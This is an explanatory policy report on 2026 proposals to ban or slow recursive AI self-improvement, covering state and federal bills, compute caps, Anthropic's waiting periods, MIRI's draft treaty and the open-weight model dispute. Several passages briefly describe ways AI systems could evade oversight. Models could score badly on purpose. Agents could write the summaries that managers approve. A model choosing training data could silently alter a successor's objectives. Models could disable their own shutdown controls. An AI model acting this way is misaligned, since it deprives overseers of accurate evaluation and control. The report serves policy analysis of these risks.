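Ban RSI, a campaign to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), held a rally outside the Capitol in Sacramento on the day McNerney introduced SB 11. The campaign's preferred rule would let large AI companies keep using today's models in their research, but not more powerful ones. More powerful models would need safeguards to prevent anyone, even inside the company, from using them for AI research, much as existing safeguards are meant to prevent models from being used for hacking. Companies would have to attack these safeguards deliberately to show that they held. Powerful AI could still monitor other systems and do safety research, as long as the work clearly did not make AI more capable.

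A freeze would give up less progress than a ban on all AI help. Suppose the pace of research would otherwise double steadily over the next year. Without a ban, companies would make 18 months' worth of progress, measured at today's pace. Under the freeze, they would make 12 months' worth. If today's pace is already twice what it would be without AI, a ban on all AI help would leave them with 6 months' worth.

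Ban RSI says that research would continue "at its current brisk pace", but progress could slow as discoveries get harder to find. It could also speed up, because companies can get more out of a model without making it more powerful, for instance by improving its tools, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, or by buying more chips and running more copies.

The campaign suggests measuring power by cost as well as by the Epoch Capabilities Index that METR used. Including cost would presumably stop a company from switching to a model that is no more capable but much cheaper to run, but it would not account for better tools. The campaign also acknowledges that a company could deliberately make its models score badly.

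The safeguards could also hinder people outside the AI companies. Much AI research is ordinary programming, so a company training its next model and a university group training a small weather model might make the same request to speed up a piece of code. A strong model that refused the company might well refuse the university group too. Exempting safety research raises a similar problem. Anthropic's project on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones was safety research, but a good way to supervise strong models would also make them easier to train.

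### Which work each definition covers

Three examples help to compare the proposals:

- An engineer at an AI company asks a coding model to fix a fault in the software that trains the next model, then checks the result and merges it.
- A model writes the text for its own fine-tuning, as in MIT's SEAL project, where people chose the subject and the method.
- AI agents set a research goal, train a successor, test it and put it to work without anyone's approval, and the successor then does the same.

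| Proposal | Engineer with a coding model | Model writing its own training data | Loop without human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban RSI's definition: AI doing the work of building more powerful AI | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ban RSI's preferred rule: no AI stronger than today's in AI research | Allowed with today's models | Allowed with today's models | Forbidden once a successor is stronger than today's models |
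| Human Control Over AI Act, as summarised | Probably allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Improvement "without human intervention", as the Focal explains the term | Allowed | Allowed while people direct the process | Covered |
| UK bill | Allowed, unless a precursor | Allowed, unless a precursor | Forbidden if the result could defeat the authorities, or as a precursor |
| AB 1 | Allowed after a risk assessment | Allowed after a risk assessment | A risk to assess and address before use |

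The campaign's definition is the broadest. Applied literally, it would cover an engineer who uses a coding model to repair training software, because the model is doing some of the work of building a more powerful AI. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, a law with this wording would forbid much of the company's daily engineering. Ban RSI accepts that AI already helps to build AI and calls the difference "a matter of degree", so its preferred rule limits the model's power rather than banning the activity.

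Under that rule, a company could let today's models train a successor without approval. The rule would apply only when the successor was stronger than today's models and began its own research. This would stop the self-improvement loop after one round, but only if someone measured the successor's capability before it started work.

A ban that covers only AI improvement without human intervention leaves ordinary engineering alone, but a company could evade it too easily. For example, agents might choose the training data, design the rewards and write the tests, and a manager might then approve the run after reading a summary that the agents also wrote. The ban might not apply because a person intervened. But the danger it is meant to prevent can still arise if people no longer understand what they are approving, and people at Anthropic can hardly review everything carefully when tens of thousands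 of agents are working there.

The summary of Khanna's bill applies the words "on their own" to models that change their objectives or controls, but it is unclear whether those words also apply to models that recursively self-improve. If so, SEAL would be legal, because people ran the process. If not, a court would have to decide whether a model that writes one batch of its own training data is improving itself "recursively".

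The ban on models that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls is the bill's best-targeted provision. It describes the dangerous act directly, and almost nobody would lose anything useful if models could not switch off their own controls. But a model's objectives result from training and are not written down in one place where an inspector could see a change. A model that selects training data can therefore alter its successor's objectives without taking any step that looks like doing so.

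According to Mowshowitz's summary, AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk that developers would have to assess and address before they used a model internally or released it. It does not prohibit self-improvement. A broad definition does less damage in this kind of law than in a ban, because a company whose work falls under it has to examine the risk but does not automatically have to stop. However, an assessment before first use concerns the model, while a self-improvement loop depends on how a company connects many models and how much authority it gives them. A company could pass the assessment and then remove its human reviewers, unless the law also required a new assessment when working practices changed.

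AB 1 would also apply only to companies that train the most advanced models. Mowshowitz gives the threshold as 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) adds that the strictest duties, including having outside evaluators inside the company, apply to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Such a limit matters as much as the definition of self-improvement, because it would exempt a university project like SEAL, and most programmers who use free tools such as CodeEvolve, however the law defined the term. It would also exempt a small group that found a much cheaper way to automate research, although that group would still need a great deal of computing power to train a frontier model.

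A law could also restrict some uses of AI in AI research more than others. Microsoft has published a white paper that calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, according to Newsweek. One version of such a law might leave coding assistance unrestricted, require independent checks when AI prepares training data or rewards, and forbid a successor system from starting work without human approval. This would allow ordinary engineering while requiring more than a signature for riskier work. But regulators would need to know how much of the research AI was doing, and they currently depend on companies to tell them.

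### Measuring before banning

Two members of the US House, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, want the government to collect that information first. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in 2026, would give new tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, lists three provisions. CAISI would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work nobody had reviewed. Federal tests before deployment would have to measure directly whether a model can do AI research autonomously.

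Whitesides argues that Washington is "flying blind" about how fast companies are automating research. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this, since it covered only one company and most of the key evidence stayed secret. If CAISI collected the same figures from several companies every few months, it could show whether the doubled pace at Anthropic was typical and whether it was still rising. The figure for unreviewed work would be particularly useful because it is relevant to the weakness of definitions that accept any human approval.

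The bill would take away almost no capability. A company would spend some staff time gathering figures, and its models would go through an additional test. The bill would also prevent nothing. The sponsors' summary mentions no level of automation at which restrictions would begin, and evaluators would have authority to request figures but not to compel companies to provide them. The provision concerns companies that work with federal evaluators, so a company without a testing agreement might not have to answer.

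Whether to measure before banning depends largely on how much time is left. If full recursive self-improvement is ten years away, a few years of good data would lead to a much better law at little risk. Woodside thinks it could possibly begin in 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers that year. If they are right, Congress might not get useful figures until after it needed to decide. The forecasts are uncertain, but a government that bans too early loses months of progress and can lift the ban, while one that waits too long may no longer be able to stop the process.

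Supporters of a ban also need the measurements. Ban RSI calls for a limit at the level of today's models, which nobody can enforce without regularly testing new ones. Khanna's agency would have to judge whether a proposed activity was safe enough to approve. A law could require data collection immediately and specify in advance which result would trigger a restriction, so that Congress would not have to start a new debate when the danger is greatest. Whitesides's bill, as his office describes it, has no such trigger.

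### Rivals abroad

Critics of a national ban can object that companies in other countries would keep developing self-improving AI. The leading country would then give up its advantage, and the hazard would arise anyway, under a government less inclined to deal with it.

The size of the lead lost to a ban depends on what the ban covers. The earlier estimates put the loss from a 12-month ban on all AI help at 2.8 to 8 months. A rival that kept up the faster pace and started the year three months behind would probably be ahead by the end of it, while one that started a year behind would still be behind. A ban on loops without human approval would sacrifice no lead until somebody could build one. After that, the loss could be large, because a rival with a working loop might improve faster with each round. The objection is therefore weak against a narrow ban today, but would become strong at about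 the time the ban began to restrict what developers could do.

Some supporters reply that nobody wins such a race. The California state senator Josh Becker, who introduced SB 27, says the race cannot be won by building a system that people can neither understand nor control (Newsweek). This argument is persuasive if loss of control is likely, because a rival that built such a system first would lose control of it too. Someone who thinks a rival has a fair chance of keeping control will still worry about the rival building it first.

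Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has an answer in the bill. According to Stan, it calls for the US administration to seek binding agreements with other countries and to use selective export controls to discourage China and other rival states from developing dangerous systems. Export controls could help if they covered chips, since research needs computing power as well as labour. Greenblatt's formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how strict they would have to be. Under that formula, Kwa's estimated increase in research labour would make a rival's research 1.77 times as fast. To cancel this gain, export controls would have to cut the rival's computing power to about 28% of what it would otherwise have been, because 0.28^0.45 is roughly 1/1.77. Weaker controls would slow the rival down but not make up for a broad ban at home.

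Ban RSI answers that a faster American programme would not keep its advantage, because China can easily steal its results. The campaign says that a small start-up needed only 12 hours to break into Anthropic's internal messaging system, where it could have taken the company's research secrets. If rivals depend heavily on copying, slowing the leader would slow them too, and companies would gain time to secure their systems. The argument is weaker for rivals that make their own discoveries, and stolen methods are of limited use to a country without the chips to apply them. The campaign would ideally make its ban part of an international treaty, but thinks that someone has to move first.

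Each side of an agreement would need a way to check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count chips and see large data centres, but a self-improving loop is software that runs on the same machines as permitted research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories evidently thought that the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development still had to be built. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

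The bans would take effect without waiting for such tools or a treaty. The British bill would forbid development at home while ministers sought a worldwide agreement. According to the reported summary of Khanna's bill, the end of the American ban would depend on domestic safeguards and an agency's approval. Neither account mentions a clause that would lift the ban if other countries refused to join.

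## Limits on computing power in place of a prohibition

A ban on self-improving AI needs a definition of self-improvement, and the definitions proposed so far either cover everyday engineering or are easy to evade. Some proposals avoid the problem by limiting the computing power that companies use for research, since every new idea needs testing on chips, whether it came from a person or an AI system. Others would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. These limits slow research without stopping it, so they should sacrifice less capability than a broad ban.

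### What a smaller share of chips costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends 60% of its computing power on research and the rest on serving customers, and that a new law caps the research share at 40%. If progress grows with the square root of research compute, the new pace is

√(40/60) ≈ 0.82

times the old one, or about 18% slower. In 12 months the company would make the progress it could otherwise have made in 9.8 months, so the cap would cost it 2.2 months. A 12-month ban on all AI help would cost 6 months if AI has doubled the pace of research. Greenblatt's formula, which raises compute to the power 0.45 instead of 0.5, gives nearly the same slowdown, about 17%.

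To halve the pace of progress, the company would have to cut its research compute by three quarters, from 60% of its total compute to 15%. A moderate cap therefore slows progress only slightly, so both the progress lost and the time gained are small.

The calculation leaves out AI labour. A company's AI agents run on chips too, and if the law counts those chips as research, a cap reduces the labour as well as the experiments. If AI did all the research and the cap cut both labour and experiments by a third, the pace in Greenblatt's formula would also fall by a third, not by 17%. The same cap would therefore slow a company more as it automated more of its work.

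### SB 27 in California

Senator Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine its wording in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project and advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are well informed but not neutral.

The bill covers any company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both computing and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker said this would mean the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From 1 April 2027, these companies would face two limits:

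- They could use no more than a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- For a set period after the last change to a frontier model's weights, they could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. They could not use it to automate frontier research, or use its output to make material improvements to the design or training of frontier models.

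The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet say how much progress it would give up. It also contains no minimum for safety work, though the California Office of Emergency Services could set one from July 2027 and could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the wait every quarter. Before acting, the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

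Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on what their frontier models can do and how they divide their computing power among research, reducing risks and serving customers. The reports would include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work. Outsiders would learn much more from monthly figures on five companies than from METR's single assessment of Anthropic, provided the figures were accurate.

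Lifland and colleagues favor combining the two limits because they work at different times. The cap slows research from the first day. The wait has little effect while each new model is only slightly better than the last, because the company can keep using the old one. It matters more once AI does all the research and each generation works much faster than the one before, because the company would then have to do its research with the much slower model during every wait.

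The bill would delay future models but not take existing ones away from the public. Customers could use a new model during the waiting period, and a company that had to move chips out of research might offer them more capacity or lower prices.

### Ways around the limits

Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about setting caps as a fraction of compute.

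A cap on the fraction of computing power used for research does not limit the total amount of research. A company with 100,000 chips that uses 60,000 of them for research could meet a 40% cap by moving 20,000 chips to other work, or by buying 50,000 more and using them all to serve customers. In the second case it would do as much research as before, and a law meant to slow AI down would have encouraged a new data centre. Few companies could do this quickly, because they would need to find both the chips and the customers. Over several years, though, a growing industry could do more research every year without breaking the cap.

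Capping the fraction of computing power used for research also treats companies unequally. Under a 40% cap, a company with many customers might already comply, while a rival with few customers that used 80% for research would have to halve its research compute. That would slow its research by 29% if progress grows with the square root of research compute. An absolute limit on research chips would avoid both problems, but regulators would have to choose the number and defend it as chips improved.

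Lifland and colleagues are more worried about the threshold of 10^25 operations. The waiting period applies only to models above it, so a company could do its research with a new model just below it. Training methods are improving so fast that such a model could probably outperform the larger but older models that companies could use under a waiting period of several months. If companies could also use small models to get around the cap, the bill would achieve even less. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

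The bill also does not stop a covered company from selling a new model to a start-up that does AI research. The start-up would not have to wait, and its work would not count towards the seller's cap. If the seller got the results back, it would have outsourced the restricted work.

Enforcement would be weak at first. Each company could choose how to count its operations, and so pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. A company with many kinds of chips would have more room to do this. Independent evaluators would not have to verify the reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit companies in the meantime. Only the attorney general could seek penalties. A fine could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. At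 $1 million a day, a company would pay $365 million a year for one violation, which the largest developers could treat as a business expense.

Even so, Lifland and colleagues strongly support SB 27. They think it could, "quite optimistically", gain about a year for safety research and negotiating a longer slowdown. They also fear it will come too late, because one of them has a median forecast of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a month after the limits would begin.

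A company that slows down voluntarily loses ground to its competitors, whereas a rule for all the leading companies holds them all back, even if not equally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker when he presented the bill, said companies skip basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind", White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

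### Limiting the result instead

If better methods let companies do more with less computing power, a limit could apply to the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A lower score usually means a more capable model. Developers would stay within the limits until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic has since published relative perplexity figures for its models, as Mowshowitz notes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

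A perplexity limit would catch a company that reached a forbidden level with fewer chips, which a compute cap would miss. But it would not catch improvements made later, during fine-tuning, and companies could cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly but still do excellent research. They consider the limit worth having alongside other measures but weaker than other proposals for slowing development.

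### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic has adopted a short waiting period without a law requiring it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the main training run (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He also announced that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable.

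Amodei calls such a wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", referring to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the steps to cost the company much.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters did not expect the training delay to gain much time either. Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that, in their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks.

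The figure is less surprising given how much work continues during the delay. Anthropic has postponed one large training run, but its staff and their AI agents can keep running smaller experiments, perhaps on some of the chips the large run would have used. Whatever they learn by January will go into the new model, which should make it better than one trained from November. They can also keep improving existing models through fine-tuning. The delay binds only Anthropic, so it barely changes the date if another company was going to reach the dangerous capability first. It could matter more than the median suggests if Anthropic was going to be first.

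The 14-day wait may gain more time than the longer training delay, because it applies again to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up. In the model, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait postponed it by 126. The gains are small because researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait gains only about a third of a year. These results depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI will improve, so the ratio between the two delays is probably more reliable than their exact lengths.

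The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, but only if research stopped completely during each wait.

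A stricter version, suggested by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, would require companies to make a model public before they use it for their own AI research. Outsiders would then see each model before it helped to build the next, and no company could keep a large secret lead. Mowshowitz fears that the incentives would be too perverse. A company might, for example, release an unsafe model so that it could start using it.

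Amodei would go no further than a slowdown. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

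### A draft international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that warns superintelligence could kill everyone, has drafted an agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the scale of AI training and research into more powerful AI. The limits would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers example wording, with numbers that the drafters describe as guesses that need further study.

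The draft sets its limits by the number of operations in a training run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report to an international agency before starting |
| More than 10^23, for further training of a finished model | Banned |
| More than 10^24, for any run | Banned, unless the agency grants an exception |

For a run that must be reported, the developer would hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline. The agency could also order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. The ban on larger runs starts at a tenth of the level at which SB 27 treats a model as a frontier model, so no company could train a successor to today's leading models at anywhere near their present scale.

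The draft relies on chip controls to verify these limits. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips into facilities they declare to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors could visit the facilities and use technical methods to check what kind of work the chips are doing.

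The size limit fits the ban on large training runs well. Sixteen H100s would need two years at their full rated speed to perform 10^24 operations, and longer in practice because training never reaches that speed. A group with an undeclared cluster therefore could not quickly train a large model from scratch. It could break the limit on further training much sooner, because the same chips could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks at full speed. The draft would be better at preventing new frontier models than at preventing secret improvements to existing ones.

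Counting chips is also not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. *Article VIII* of the draft therefore restricts research in five areas:

- better methods for creating frontier models
- training methods that spread the work over many places or run on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

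The agency would classify each project in these areas as banned or as controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. Countries could not fund, publish or teach banned research.

These rules apply to research by people as well as by AI systems, so the draft does not need to define self-improvement. SEAL, in which a model learned to write its own training data, would probably fall under the first area. So would the search that made a training program for Gemini 23% faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine might be exempt, because it changed only the tools around a model, and the draft's definition excludes methods that do not alter a model's weights. That exemption would also protect the many programmers who write better prompts or build software around existing models.

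Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using today's AI and find new uses for it. The agency could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, if two thirds of its executive council agreed. But the agreement would stop progress in general-purpose models, including progress that people would have made without AI. A ban on AI help would let people continue that work at their old speed, whereas the agreement would stop much of it, so the frontier could lose almost a full year of progress for each year the agreement was in force.

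The research rules would be the hardest part to enforce, because a mathematician may discover a better training method with a few chips and a notebook. A ban on publishing the result would also raise problems under US free-speech law. In a 1979 case cited in the draft's notes, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules violate the First Amendment.

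If the research rules failed, the training limits would become ineffective. Suppose, hypothetically, that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. After about two years, developers could build a model that takes 10^25 operations today with 10^24, and the treaty would no longer prevent it. The agency could respond by lowering the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for up to 30 days, after which the council would have to agree.

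Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist. The longer governments take to agree, the lower the thresholds would have to start, which would bring more university projects and specialised models under the agency's control.

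## The 2026 dispute in Washington over open-weight models

MIRI's draft treaty would stop developers from training powerful models, whereas a limit on open weights applies only once a model exists. The US government considered such a limit in 2024 and decided against it. Officials took the idea up again in July 2026, after Chinese companies had published several strong models. The debate was still about whether open weights are dangerous, but it now also covered what American law could do about models that a company in Beijing gives away.

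### The decision of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with publicly available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study and received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concludes that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks, develop benchmarks for judging them, and restrict access only if the risks grew.

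NTIA recognised that a developer cannot recall published weights or stop people from fine-tuning away the safeguards. The French company Mistral had published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. But people can run an open model on their own computers, which protects confidential data in fields such as health care and finance, though it also means the developer cannot see misuse. NTIA weighed only the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and other technologies already allow, so that open models would not face stricter rules than equally dangerous alternatives.

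The plan relied on having some warning. NTIA wanted the government to measure how long capabilities of the leading closed models take to appear in open ones, which would show officials how much time they had to act. NTIA also admitted that evidence of danger might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

Most of the companies that NTIA named as publishers of open weights were American, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, so Congress could have ordered them to stop. Since 2025, however, the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The warning time has also turned out to be short in at least one dangerous field. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, in September 2026, an American developer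 reported that a Chinese open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China.

### Kimi K3 and the return of a ban

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). A week before the weights were published, the news outlet Axios reported that the Trump administration might move against Chinese models. According to Zhang's summary of that report (2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*), parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models before, and Kimi's success revived those efforts. American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheaper and nearly as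 good.

Officials were considering ways to discourage this without an outright ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). They could restrict government purchases, issue security warnings, or add Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled technology. A panel of several agencies had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to that list. The administration held off in June to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

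The administration's main public complaint was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it theft and said the government could impose sanctions for it. Some claimed Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The technology writer Mike Masnick doubts this because Fable 5 had been available only briefly (Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

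The broader accusation has more support. In September three US security agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (pieces of text) from American frontier models since at least late 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). China's commerce ministry credits its companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Both explanations could be true, since a laboratory can do original research and also train on a rival's answers.

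### Who would have to obey

The possible measures would bind different people, and most would not affect existing copies, though people in the debate often spoke of "a ban" as a single measure.

| Measure | Who would have to obey | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Developers under American law | Remain usable |
| Ban on hosting or using unapproved models | American download sites, cloud companies and businesses | Illegal to use in the US, but still usable abroad or in secret |
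| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Agencies delete theirs; private users keep theirs |
| Sanctions or Entity List | Americans who deal with the listed company | Remain usable, unless the rules also forbid running the model |
| Export controls | Companies that send controlled technology abroad or give foreigners access to it | Remain usable |
| Mandatory testing | Developers who want to release a model in the US | Remain usable, unless failing the test triggers a ban |

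A U.S. ban on publishing model weights would bind Meta and American start-ups such as Reflection AI but not China's Moonshot, so it would remove the American open-weight alternatives to Chinese models.

A ban on hosting and use would reach further. The journalist Tony Peng objects that people around the world share weights within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, responds in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies must follow American law. He adds that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still obtain them.

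The size of the best models supports MacCarthy's argument. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes. Holding it in fast memory would require 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, costing about $560,000 at 2025 prices. Few people who download the model can run it at a useful speed without renting computers. But the argument is much weaker for small models that fit on a desktop computer, and for anyone who can rent from a cloud company outside the United States. MacCarthy concedes the second point and says the remedy is cooperation with China.

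A ban on use would also have to define "Chinese model". JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how it would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative on a server in Europe. Such derivatives are common. In June, for example, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Companies can also rename a model and put it inside other products, so a business may not know it is using a Chinese model. A ban on every descendant would make much American software illegal, but companies could avoid a ban on only the original files by fine-tuning them a little.

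Putting a laboratory on the Entity List mainly makes it harder for the company to buy American chips and software. That may weaken its next model, but it doesn't stop people from downloading the models it has already published. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* suggests that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. But Zhipu, which made the September model that could build cyberattacks, was already on the list, and anyone could still download the model's weights. Financial sanctions would also cut off payments, which would hurt a company that sells hosted access more than one whose users pay nothing.

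### The industry letter

Supporters of open weights organised quickly. On 22 July the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter arguing that start-ups should keep access to foreign models. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator surveyed founders in its own network, so the figure may not hold for businesses in general.

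Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) followed two days later, with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier, and that they help defenders as well as attackers. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to punish unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general, because developers also use it legitimately.

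By the following Tuesday the letter had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. OpenAI's signature was surprising because its head of strategic futures had recently argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that both claims misunderstand how markets create value. Schnapper-Casteras recalls that in 2000 the head of Microsoft, which now defends open weights, described the free operating system Linux in much the same way.

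### Anthropic's position and the charge against it

Anthropic published its own statement in late July. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address its two concerns. The first is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. This danger does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model may be one that it trains in secret for its army. The second is that people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights make such attacks harder to prevent, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

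Anthropic proposed three other measures:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and prevent smuggling
- act against distillation on an industrial scale, which gives Chinese developers better models than their chips would otherwise allow
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and exempt weaker ones such as those from universities and start-ups

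In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting "to ban everything that makes them good". He sees distillation as a form of learning and finds the complaint hypocritical, because frontier companies trained their models on whatever text they could get, and Anthropic had to pay a large settlement over pirated books. He also notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. It would therefore profit if its rivals' open models became weaker or rarer. The letter is open to similar suspicion, since Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open weights.

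Masnick's charge is partly right. Chip controls and action on distillation would not forbid anyone to publish weights, but they would leave Chinese companies with less to publish. The testing rule could work as a ban for the most capable models. A closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass because its developer can filter requests and block users, but an open model with the same knowledge would fail if testers assumed that someone would remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Anthropic's proposal would leave open models alone below the capability level at which testing began, but its statement doesn't settle what that level would be or how testers would treat removable safeguards.

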